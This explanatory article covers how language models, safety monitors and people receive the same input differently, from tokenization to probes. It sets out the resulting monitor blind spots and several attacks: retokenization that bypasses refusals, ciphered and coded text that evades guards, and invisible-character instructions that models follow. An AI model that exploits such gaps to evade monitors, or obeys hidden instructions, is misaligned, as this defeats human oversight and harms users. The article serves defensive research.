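# Input Representation and Blind Spots in AI Safety Monitoring

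## What do a model, its monitor and a person each receive from the same input?

Input representation is the form in which a system receives text, images or other material before processing it. A person sees shapes on a screen, while a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, receives lists of numbers that other software has computed from the stored text or picture. Companies that run such models usually add monitors, which check what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what it computes in between, to block dangerous requests and catch harmful behavior. A monitor also receives its input in its own form.

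A model, its monitor and a person may each receive the same input in a different form, or view, and one view may keep information that another loses. For example, a file can contain characters that the screen does not show, and resizing a picture can remove its small print. Monitoring works only if the monitor can recover everything the model can act on, so a difference between views can create a safety gap.

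### From shapes to numbers

When the word "penguin" appears on a screen, the eye receives seven shapes, which typographers call glyphs. The computer stores the word as seven character codes from a worldwide standard called Unicode, in which "p" is 112 and "e" is 101. A font supplies the shapes when the word is displayed. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its principles, states the rule as "characters, not glyphs" and notes that two programs may well display the same text differently. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 codes, and version 18.0 brought the number of characters to 172,808, according to the Unicode Consortium (2026), in *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0*.

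The shapes a reader sees do not match character codes one to one. A single accented letter may be stored as one code or as a sequence of two. Letters from different scripts have separate codes even when they look the same. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", for example, are different characters to a computer but usually look identical to a reader, and such pairs are called look-alike characters. Unicode also contains format characters, which have no shape of their own but affect the characters around them. These are among the invisible characters that a file can contain without a reader noticing.

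Computers store and transmit each code as one or more bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The most common scheme, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per character; 98.5% of websites used it in 2025, according to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). An unaccented English letter takes one byte with the same value as its code, so "penguin" becomes 112, 101, 110, 103, 117, 105, 110. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, and a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same to a person reading the screen, but any program that compares bytes will find a difference, because the first is stored as 97 and the second as 208, 176.

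For most language models, a program called a tokenizer first groups the bytes of a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin" (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). Each token has a number, its place in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) in a table whose values it learned during training (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*).

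So the model receives "penguin" as two vectors, neither of which lists the word's letters. Models still learn a good deal about spelling, which shows that a reader can recover information it doesn't receive directly. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models encoded information about the letters inside a token without direct access to them, with larger models generally encoding more than smaller ones.

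### How byte-pair encoding makes tokens

Byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a vocabulary, began in 1994 as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller pieces. This version starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighboring symbols occurs in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

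The toy example has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of each word, and spaces in the table separate the current symbols.

| Pair joined | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| r and · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| l and o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
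| lo and w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| e and r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

Each joined pair occurs twice in this dictionary. Several other pairs also occur twice at the start, so the order of the joins depends partly on how the program breaks ties. The vocabulary grows from eleven symbols (ten letters and the dot) to fifteen.

The tokenizer can also encode "lower", a word that does not appear in its training text. It splits the word into letters and applies the same four joins in the same order, which produces "low" and "er·". The method is attractive because a fixed vocabulary can cover new words while giving frequent strings short encodings. Real vocabularies are far larger than the one in this example. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) lists about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.2, 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 262,000 for Google's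 Gemma 3.

A tokenizer splits text unlike its training data into smaller pieces, because the letter sequences in that text were too rare to get their own tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan ran a 613-character English passage through GPT-4o's tokenizer and got 128 tokens. The same passage in a simple cipher, still 613 characters, produced 294 tokens.

Sennrich and colleagues started from characters, but many current tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes. Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 do this, whereas Gemma keeps whole characters and falls back on single bytes for rare ones. Both methods can encode any text, but a token may then hold only part of a character. Firestone and colleagues show a line of Sanskrit whose opening letter spans two tokens, neither of which is a letter by itself. Several widely used programs for running language models garbled such characters because they turned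 tokens back into text piece by piece, so the text on the screen differed slightly from what the model had generated.

Designers also impose rules before any counting starts. Most tokenizers first split text at spaces, so "New York" can never be a single token, however common it is. GPT-2's tokenizer separates "we" from "'ll", while the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, may keep "we'll" whole. Two models can therefore receive quite different sequences from the same sentence, and a guard built on one model family may not receive the same tokens as a model from another.

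Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, changing only the tokenizer. The models differed notably on standard tests. The comparison is imperfect because every model trained on the same number of tokens, but some tokenizers pack more text into a token, so one model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and another on 471. However, packing is itself a property of the tokenizer, and it seems fair to conclude that how text is cut into tokens in itself affects what a model can do.

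### One text, many divisions

A tokenizer normally divides the same text into the same tokens every time. This default division is called the canonical tokenization, and it is rarely the only valid one. For example, Llama 3 divides "penguin" into [p, enguin] by default, but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so [peng, uin] is valid too. Retokenization means choosing another valid division without changing any characters.

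A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbors, and a tokenizer can either cut or not cut at each gap, so there are at most 2^(n−1) ways to divide the string. "Penguin" has six gaps and at most 64 divisions. A sentence of 50 characters has at most 2^49, around 560 trillion. The true number is smaller because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. With the toy vocabulary above, "lower·" has six symbols and at most 32 divisions, but only nine are valid, because there are three ways to build "low" and, for each of those, three ways to build "er·".

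Turning tokens into text always gives one result, because the program just joins the pieces, but this discards the boundaries between them. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a log that stores a conversation as text keeps every character but doesn't record which split the model received.

This loss matters because models do not treat all divisions alike. Developers train them almost entirely on canonical sequences, and Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) point out in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that how a model interprets other sequences depends on habits it happened to pick up in training. A model may even refuse a request in one division and answer it in another.

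### From pictures to patches

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. Software usually resizes the grid to dimensions the model accepts, then cuts it into equal squares called patches. In one well-known design, the resized picture is 224 pixels on each side and each patch is 16, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the model converts into a vector that serves much the same purpose as a text token's vector. Newer models often accept larger pictures, but they also have limits. A letter-size page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.4 million pixels, and the 224-pixel version has about 50,000, so resizing erases anything small on the page before the model receives it. A monitor with a different input size receives a different picture, and a text-only monitor receives none.

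### What each kind of monitor receives

A guard is a classifier, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that commercial systems usually have one filter that checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it and another that checks the response before the user sees it. Guards do not all get the same text. Llama Guard 3, an open guard from Meta, takes the prompt and the finished response and returns a yes-or-no judgment, according to *ReasoningGuard* (2025). In many pipelines, the guard receives both texts but has instructions to judge only the response. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) explains this practice as a way to keep the user's intent separate from the model's behavior.

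An earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards used one classifier for prompts and another that received only responses. Testers got the guarded model to write responses in coded language, which looked innocent without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for the pair, a single classifier that receives the response along with the prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. The new rate is uncertain because it is based on only two weaknesses. The new classifier was also a larger model than the response filter it replaced, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude, though the researchers doubt that this last difference mattered much. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, since a response whose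 meaning depends on the prompt cannot be judged without it.

Other monitors are general-purpose language models that read transcripts. The operator gives the monitor instructions about what to look for, followed by the record of what the monitored model received and did. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a simple form of this, for user inputs only, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They appended each input to a fixed detection prompt, passed the combined text to a Gemini model and extracted a verdict from its reply. For an AI agent, the transcript may also include commands, files and written reasoning. A monitor of this type can apply broad knowledge to unfamiliar cases, but one as capable as the monitored model can double the running cost. It also receives only what the record contains. When the record is plain text, the monitor's own tokenizer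 splits it again, and the token boundaries that the monitored model received are lost.

Probes work from activations, the numbers that the monitored model computes internally at a given layer. Suppose an input has n tokens. At the chosen layer the model produces one vector for each, x₁ to xₙ. The simplest probe has a single learned vector w. It multiplies w with each x, entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score per token, and averages the scores:

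score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe converts the result to a value between 0 and 1 and flags the input if that value exceeds a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. On prompts about cyberattacks, the best probes from Kramár and colleagues were about as accurate as large Gemini models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

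A probe gets the input as the monitored model has processed it, with the same tokens and interpretation, which a text filter does not. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers seem to pick up partly different signals, so combining them worked better than using either alone. A probe can still miss a signal, because averaging scores over a long input can hide a short one. If ten tokens score +5 and another 9,990 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for an input with no signal. Google's team found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. The information had reached these probes but was lost in the final step, so part of the team's remedy was to use the highest scores instead of the average.

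### When a difference becomes a blind spot

A blind spot is a difference in what two readers can recover from the same input. The definition refers to recovery because a reader can receive an input in full and still be unable to interpret it. A guard receives every byte of a ciphered text, for example, but Zychlinski and Kainan note that guards often fail to interpret such text where the model behind them succeeds. The table shows who can read a given signal, such as an instruction hidden in a document, and what follows in each case.

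| Person | Monitor | Monitored model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary input; no blind spot |
| No | Yes | Yes | The person is unaware, but the monitor can still block it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous unless a person happens to check |
| No | No | Yes | Dangerous, with nobody placed to notice |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | An instruction has no effect; a flag may be a false alarm |
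| Yes | No | No | An instruction has no effect; a warning or a fact goes unused |
| Yes | Misreads | Misreads in the same way | The error goes uncorrected |

The rows that matter most for security are those where the monitored model can read something the monitor cannot. A simple case is writing inside a picture when the only monitor takes just text. The user and the model can both read the writing, but the monitor has nothing to classify. Ciphered text often belongs one row further down, since a person can't read it either. With invisible characters, a monitor has at least a chance to react, because software receives their codes even though the screen shows nothing. Version 18.0 of Unicode recommends that programs display one group of invisible characters when a text misuses them, because research has shown that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

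An instruction that the monitored model cannot read has no effect on it, even if a person or a monitor can read it. An attacker who disguises a message from a monitor must therefore keep it legible to the model. Legibility is a matter of degree, although the table records it as "yes" or "no". When Geh and colleagues gave three models simple questions, accuracy declined gradually as the tokenization moved further from the canonical one. A model may recover enough of a damaged text to act on it while missing details.

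The failure in the last row can happen without an attacker. Suppose a scanned prescription reads 1.5 milligrams, but resizing the image erases the decimal point, so the model reports 15. A monitor that checks the report against the same resized image will find that they match, and a probe on the model's activations will find a representation of 15. Only a reader with the original page can detect the error.

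## Why can a model refuse a text and then answer the same text cut into different tokens?

Retokenization can turn a refusal into an answer because understanding a request and refusing it depend on different training. Models learn to recover meaning from unfamiliar tokens by training on large amounts of ordinary text, but they learn to refuse almost entirely on canonical tokens, the ones the tokenizer normally produces. When the same text is split differently, a model may still work out what the user wants while the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal weakens.

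### What models store about letters

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested how well four models of about seven billion parameters know the letters inside their tokens by asking each to spell single tokens from its own vocabulary. Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of them entirely right, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, got 58.9%.

The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict each letter of a token from its embedding, the vector that the model looks up before its first layer. For the three models with large vocabularies, these classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on the letters after it. Classifiers that read activations from later layers did much better, and in Llama 3 their accuracy rose suddenly almost halfway through the model. The models seem to rebuild much of a token's spelling while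 they work on the task.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They put words into a sentence that asked nothing about spelling, then used probes to read the words' tokens in sixteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted only accuracy beyond what simple clues, such as the word's length, could explain. All sixteen models encoded something about the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter, and about 70% of that signal was already in the embedding. This conflicts less with Hiraoka and Inui's result than it seems to, because the signal was incomplete. For the last letter, it raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points over the simple clues.

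When a model was asked about a word's spelling, a further signal appeared in its later layers, at the position where it was about to answer. This signal grew with model size, but the stored signal did not reliably do so. The answer position contained less information about a word's last letter than the word's own tokens did in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but more in one with 14 billion. Larger models appear to be better at retrieving spelling when asked, though the measurements don't show how they do it.

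Counting letters is harder for models than retrieving one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models of two to nine billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word and took the most likely next token as the answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Yet probes could read the count from earlier layers, and the researchers traced the error to parts of the last layers that lowered the score of the correct answer. The probe result calls for caution, because in tests by Acharya and colleagues, probes for counting tasks could not beat simple clues until the researchers chose examples in which those clues carried no information. The evidence that late layers push down the right answer seems stronger than the evidence that the models had the count all along, because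 it comes partly from direct interventions on the models.

Tokenization appears to cause part of the difficulty. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models for the number of characters in a string. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that fit in one token to 46.2% for words that take six or more. Words that take more tokens also tend to be longer, which explains some of the decline. However, random strings of the same lengths were often easier than English words, even though the models cannot have learned them as vocabulary. Across the benchmark's tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons between the two kinds of string showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer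 letters from the model.

These failures of small models reveal little about the best current ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on tasks that people find easy. One group of tasks covers simple arithmetic and symbol manipulation, including reversing and editing strings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on this group, where scoring required a right answer on four tries at each of four versions of a task. Some models are much less reliable when they reason less. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. A guard that has to return a verdict quickly may therefore handle letters worse than the model it protects, even if the two are otherwise similar.

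Developers could also supply the missing letters directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model whose token embeddings include information about each token's characters. This improved letter counting by 14.8% and picking the letter at a given position by 5.9%. It did not help with reversing a word. Models with and without the change both scored zero on that task and usually wrote the word forwards.

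### Tokens that a model barely learned

A few tokens are hard for a model to read even in canonical form. Developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model, often on a smaller collection of text. A string may be common enough in that collection to get its own token but rare or absent in the model's training text. The model then gets little or no training on the token, so the token's embedding carries hardly any meaning. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls such tokens under-trained and presents automatic ways to find them. Many researchers call them glitch tokens because they can make a model invent content or produce garbled text. They may also help people get around safeguards by making the input unfamiliar to the model.

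Glitch tokens are widespread. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analyzed 7,895 of them from seven well-known models and three commercial ones, and built a detector that looks for clusters of such tokens among the embeddings. *GlitchPatch* (October 2026) proposes a repair that retokenizes the affected piece of text and leaves the model unchanged. The repair suggests that a model may sometimes handle a text better when it isn't split in the canonical way.

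### How early layers put words back together

Canonical tokenization often splits words into pieces, so a model constantly has to put them back together, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts an early example in which "Libertarian" reached a model as "Libert" and "arian", and certain neurons responded to the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the result as an inner lexicon, a store of word meanings that is larger and looser than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

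A model can fail to reassemble a split word in ways that a person would not predict. Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by splitting words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole. Llama 2 has a single token for "advanced". When given "ad" and "vanced" instead, the model predicted almost the same next words, such as "technology". When given "advance" and "d", which looks like the more natural cut, it continued with "raft" and "iet", apparently because it took the "d" as the start of a new word.

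To measure success, Busigin and Pinter compared the model's late activations for the divided word, a, with those for the whole word, b:

similarity = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It tracked the model's behavior well. For split words in the top fifth for similarity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for those in the bottom fifth.

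They then copied activations from successful runs into failed ones to find which parts of the model reassemble a split word. The key steps happened in the second layer. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, passes a weak signal about the first piece to the position of the last piece. The feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, combines that signal with the last piece to form something close to the whole word. When two words differed only in their first piece, copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When they differed only in their last piece, copying the feed-forward output also closed 53%, while copying the attention output closed 1%. Attention and feed-forward parts played the same roles in all twelve models, spread over one to ten early layers. For longer words, *Defragmenting Language Models*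 (2026) reports that models tend to build up the beginning of the word piece by piece before forming the whole.

This machinery can handle text divided very differently from anything in training, though how well it does so varies greatly between models. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions cut into single characters. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 lost between 2 and 9 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the test, while the smaller Llama 3.2 lost 31 to 36 points.

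Yang and colleagues could read between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the models' activations. When they subtracted the recovered words from the activations in early layers, accuracy dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the models rely on those words. But the share of tokens recovered does not explain the differences between models. They recovered a larger share from Llama than from Qwen on every test, yet Llama still lost far more accuracy. The layer where a word becomes available may matter more than whether it becomes available at all.

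### Ability that reaches further than safety training

A model that can read unusual input may not treat it like ordinary input. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. Models learn general abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but they learn to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. When the general training covers an input but the refusal training doesn't, a model may follow the instruction competently without any of the caution it shows in plain language.

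Wei and colleagues worked with GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, both since replaced. They also described a different cause of failure, in which a prompt makes a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. Attacks that drew on both ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried. Their lasting contribution is the argument that a larger model can interpret more kinds of input, so more of its abilities can fall outside its safety training if developers do not widen that training to match. They concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity.

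Encoded requests are an imperfect test of this explanation because encoding changes the characters, so a model that answers may have missed something in the text. Guards that read look-alike or invisible characters may also have missed something. Retokenization avoids this problem. In 2025, Geh and colleagues found that changing only the token boundaries of a harmful request could make safety-trained models answer it. Since the characters are identical, any change in the answer must come from how the model processes the tokens.

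### What fades when the boundaries move

Wolf and colleagues first measured how much one extra token boundary matters in harmless sentences. They tried each of the 526 possible single cuts in 20 sentences and recorded the probability that OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, assigned to the words that followed. The median cut made those words about 10% less likely, and 39% of cuts made them more likely. Most of the harm to comprehension came from a minority of cuts. In a sentence about a river carving a canyon, for example, splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

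The researchers then looked for refusal inside the model. They trained a refusal probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using activations at the last position before the model starts to answer. They also trained a topic probe to assign each harmful prompt to one of six topics, such as fraud or weapons. They trained both probes only on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 new harmful prompts. The adversarial divisions in the table come from a search for divisions that made the model more likely to comply. The random divisions have the same number of extra tokens as the adversarial ones.

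| Division of the prompt | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random retokenization | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial retokenization | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Throughout, the topic probe stayed well above the 35% accuracy of always guessing the most common topic. Random retokenization weakened both signals, which suggests a general loss of clarity. Choosing the token splits adversarially lowered the refusal probe's score by another 28.6 points but did not lower the topic probe's. The attack therefore damages the refusal signal in particular, beyond the general loss of clarity that any deep retokenization causes.

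Unsafe answers increased in the same order. OLMo 2 gave none to 200 harmful prompts when they were tokenized canonically. It gave unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts with random retokenization and for 40.0% of prompts with adversarial retokenization.

A probe can only show that activations have changed, so Wolf and colleagues also tested whether the missing signal was the cause. They averaged the model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtracted one from the other:

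refusal direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They added this vector back while the model was answering the 80 attacked prompts that had produced unsafe responses. The model refused 78.7% of them, and only 5.0% of the answers were unsafe. A random vector of the same length produced no refusals and left 92.5% unsafe. The parts of the model that carry out a refusal were evidently still working, but the retokenized prompt had not triggered them. Adding the vector would be a poor defense, though, because in earlier tests it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

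How much meaning survives is harder to establish. Six broad topics are a coarse measure, because one or two intact words could reveal the topic even when the details of the request are lost. The answers are better evidence. Wolf and colleagues read 56 responses that their automatic judge had marked unsafe and found that 39 complied with the harmful request, nine were off topic, seven were refusals and one was broken text. In most cases, the model had understood the request well enough to help. The judge's errors also imply that the attack rates are somewhat too high, and a second automatic judge gave lower rates in every comparison. These 56 responses came from an earlier version of the test. The team ran the probes and the added vector only on OLMo 2, so we don't know how closely their account of the model's internals fits other models.

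Only people who can submit token numbers directly can use this attack, either because they run an open model themselves or because they use a service that accepts token numbers in place of text. People with full control of a model can often weaken its safeguards in other ways, so the finding probably matters more as evidence about how refusal works than as a practical threat.

This also affects the choice of monitor. A text guard applies its own tokenizer, so the attack on the main model poses no special difficulty for it, but a probe depends on the activations that the attack has disturbed. The refusal probe in this experiment is effectively such a monitor, and it labeled 68% of the attacked requests harmless.

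### Teaching a model to ignore the boundaries

An obvious remedy is to train a model on the same text cut into tokens in many ways. Wolf and colleagues proved two propositions about where to apply these different divisions, and both propositions depend on how language models learn. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

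The first proposition covers text that the model has to predict. If the tokenizer chooses among several divisions at random, the model must guess the division as well as the words, and no amount of training can remove that extra uncertainty:

token loss ≥ text loss + H(division | text)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a text can be divided into tokens in four equally likely ways, H is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss can't fall below the text loss plus that amount. The model gets closest to this minimum by learning to divide its own output at random, with the same probabilities as the tokenizer. In the experiments, a model trained on heavily retokenized answers produced non-canonical tokens 42% of the time.

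The other proposition covers text that the model only reads. The division of a prompt contains no information about what should follow, because the same words should get the same answer however they are cut. Retokenizing the prompt while keeping the answer canonical therefore leaves the lowest possible loss where it was:

minimum loss = H(answer | prompt)

Models trained this way wrote non-canonical tokens less than 0.1% of the time. But the proposition describes an ideal model that has learned everything it can, so it does not guarantee that a real model will keep its other abilities during a short period of extra training.

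The team's method, consistency training, uses two copies of the model. One stays fixed and receives the prompt in its canonical tokenization. The other receives the same prompt split into different tokens, and training adjusts it to behave like the fixed copy. Because the fixed copy's behavior serves as the standard, nobody has to label prompts as harmful or write correct answers.

One form of the method, which can be called output matching, compares the two copies' probabilities for each next token during training. If p is the fixed copy's probability for a token and s is the other copy's, the penalty is the sum of p × log(p/s) over all possible next tokens. Suppose the fixed copy would begin a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1, while the other copy, given a retokenized prompt, would do so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The penalty is then 0.9 × log 3 + 0.1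 × log(1/7), or about 0.79. It is zero when the probabilities agree. Another form, activation matching, compares the two copies' internal activations at the end of the prompt.

On OLMo 2, the success rate of adversarial retokenization fell from 40.0% to 2.0% with output matching and to 3.8% with activation matching. A version of output matching that used only the fixed copy's chosen tokens reached 3.0%. The researchers ran a new search against each trained model, so the low rates hold against attacks tailored to that model. The differences between the three methods are too small to rank them, because repeated runs of activation matching alone ranged from 1.0% to 8.0%. Training also restored the refusal signal along the same directions as before, since the original probe, unchanged, recognized between 79% and 98% of the attacked requests as harmful.

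The choice of training prompts mattered a great deal. With only harmless prompts, output matching lowered attack success only to 31.5%. It moved the activations for retokenized harmful prompts much closer to their canonical form, removing about three-quarters of the distance in the final layer, but the refusal probe did no better than before, at 33.3%. A model can thus become much more consistent in general while the small component that matters for safety remains fragile. Training only on harmful prompts had the opposite problem, as the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions. In the main experiments, just over a quarter of the training prompts were harmful, and OLMo 2's refusal rate on safe prompts that sound dangerous stayed at about 6% to 7%.

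Under output matching, extra retokenizations of each prompt could not replace extra prompts. In a test on Llama 3.2, cutting the number of distinct prompts to an eighth and making up the difference with more retokenizations of each raised attack success from 2.2% to 20.6%. A version of activation matching that also covered the answer did not show this weakness.

Every method reduced accuracy. With the three forms of consistency training, OLMo 2's scores fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on a broad knowledge test, 3.3 to 6.4 on school mathematics and 4.6 to 12.4 on following instructions. Ordinary training on retokenized prompts with ready-made answers gave similar protection but larger losses, including 18.5 points on following instructions. Smaller models lost more. Activation matching cut Llama 3.2's score on the knowledge test from 57.5% to 28.2%, barely above guessing on a four-choice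 test, and lowered Gemma 3's mathematics score by 54 points. A developer would need to check these losses for each model before adopting any of these methods.

### Misspellings and attacks that change the text

Some researchers had conjectured that models treat unusual token divisions as a kind of misspelling. If so, training on one should help with the other. Wolf and colleagues tested this by replacing eight random characters in each of 200 harmful prompts and encoding the results canonically. Before training, OLMo 2 gave unsafe answers to none of the original prompts and to 19.5% of the misspelled ones.

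After consistency training, models trained with output matching answered none of the misspelled harmful requests unsafely, and those trained with activation matching answered 1.0% unsafely, even though the training had included no misspellings. The models refused misspelled ordinary instructions no more often than before, so they had not learned to refuse everything that looked odd. The training again needed harmful prompts to work. A model trained only on harmless prompts answered 26.5% of the misspelled harmful requests unsafely, a higher rate than without consistency training.

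Protection against deliberate attacks on the text was less consistent. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each of three models answered unsafely. One attack appends a computer-generated string to the request, and another uses a search to choose which characters to change. The OLMo 2 figures for retokenization come from separate runs and differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Training | Adversarial retokenization | Appended string | Selected character changes |
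|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | None | 32.0 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| | Output matching | 0.5 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| | Activation matching | 1.5 | 17.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | None | 38.5 | 46.5 | 8.5 |
| | Output matching | 9.5 | 73.5 | 3.5 |
| | Activation matching | 4.0 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | None | 40.0 | 65.5 | 50.0 |
| | Output matching | 2.8 | 81.6 | 41.6 |
| | Activation matching | 3.2 | 45.5 | 46.7 |

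Output matching made Gemma and OLMo more vulnerable to appended strings, Gemma by 27 percentage points. Activation matching made all three models less vulnerable to them but nearly doubled Gemma's rate for character changes. The appended-string result also overstates its success, because 41% of the trained Gemma's responses in that test were broken text, such as a single repeated token, which the researchers counted as safe. A model that produces broken text gives no harmful help, but it has not learned to recognize the request and refuse it.

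## What can software read in a document that a person cannot see?

A document can contain characters, sentences or whole paragraphs that never appear on the screen. Software that reads the stored file still receives them, and an AI system may treat them as part of the document. Attackers can use this hidden text for prompt injection, which means planting instructions for a model in material that it processes for someone else, and a user who opens the document will see nothing wrong with it.

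### Why invisible characters exist

Most invisible characters have ordinary uses in typesetting. The Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23* explains that layout controls influence where lines break, which shapes a font uses and which direction text runs.

| Family | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Joiners and non-joiners | Control whether neighboring letters connect in scripts such as Arabic, and merge several emoji into one |
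| Direction controls | Keep words in order when a line mixes, for example, Hebrew and English |
| Soft hyphens and zero-width spaces | Mark places where a line may break |
| Variation selectors | Choose between forms of a character, such as a plain and a colored heart |
| Tag characters | Once labeled the language of a text; now form part of the flags of England, Scotland and Wales |

The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* says that software that doesn't support one of these characters should draw nothing in its place. For most other unsupported characters, it should draw a placeholder, such as an empty box. The rule lets an old program show newer text without clutter, but it also means that readers see nothing when somebody inserts these characters where they have no function.

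The Unicode Consortium began to reconsider this after outside groups proposed using variation selectors to attach invisible data to plain text. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) listed contexts in which an invisible character is misplaced, such as a tag character outside a valid flag. They recommended that programs show a placeholder there, because misplaced characters can hide information from users. The proposal was written for Unicode 18.0. Its advice helps people only once programs adopt it, and does not change what a model receives.

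A tokenizer encodes invisible characters like any others because it has no information about how text appears on a screen. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) compiled 121 invisible characters and found that ten tokenizers, including GPT-4o's, reliably recognized sequences of them. The sequences also survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, and the public chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out. Developers could strip such characters before tokenization, but careless stripping would damage scripts and emoji that need them.

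### Following invisible instructions

A model that receives invisible characters may still be unable to interpret them. Graves (2026) tested this in *Reverse CAPTCHA* with 30 harmless trivia questions, adding an instruction in invisible characters to give an answer different from the correct one. Graves tested two kinds of invisible characters, zero-width characters and tag characters, on five models with and without a code execution tool. A response counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Graves graded 8,308 responses, including some to control questions without hidden text.

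| Model | Released | Compliance without tools | Compliance with code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Code execution made such a difference because it let a model translate the hidden characters with a short program instead of having to recognize them itself. When models with the tool complied, their responses typically contained such a program.

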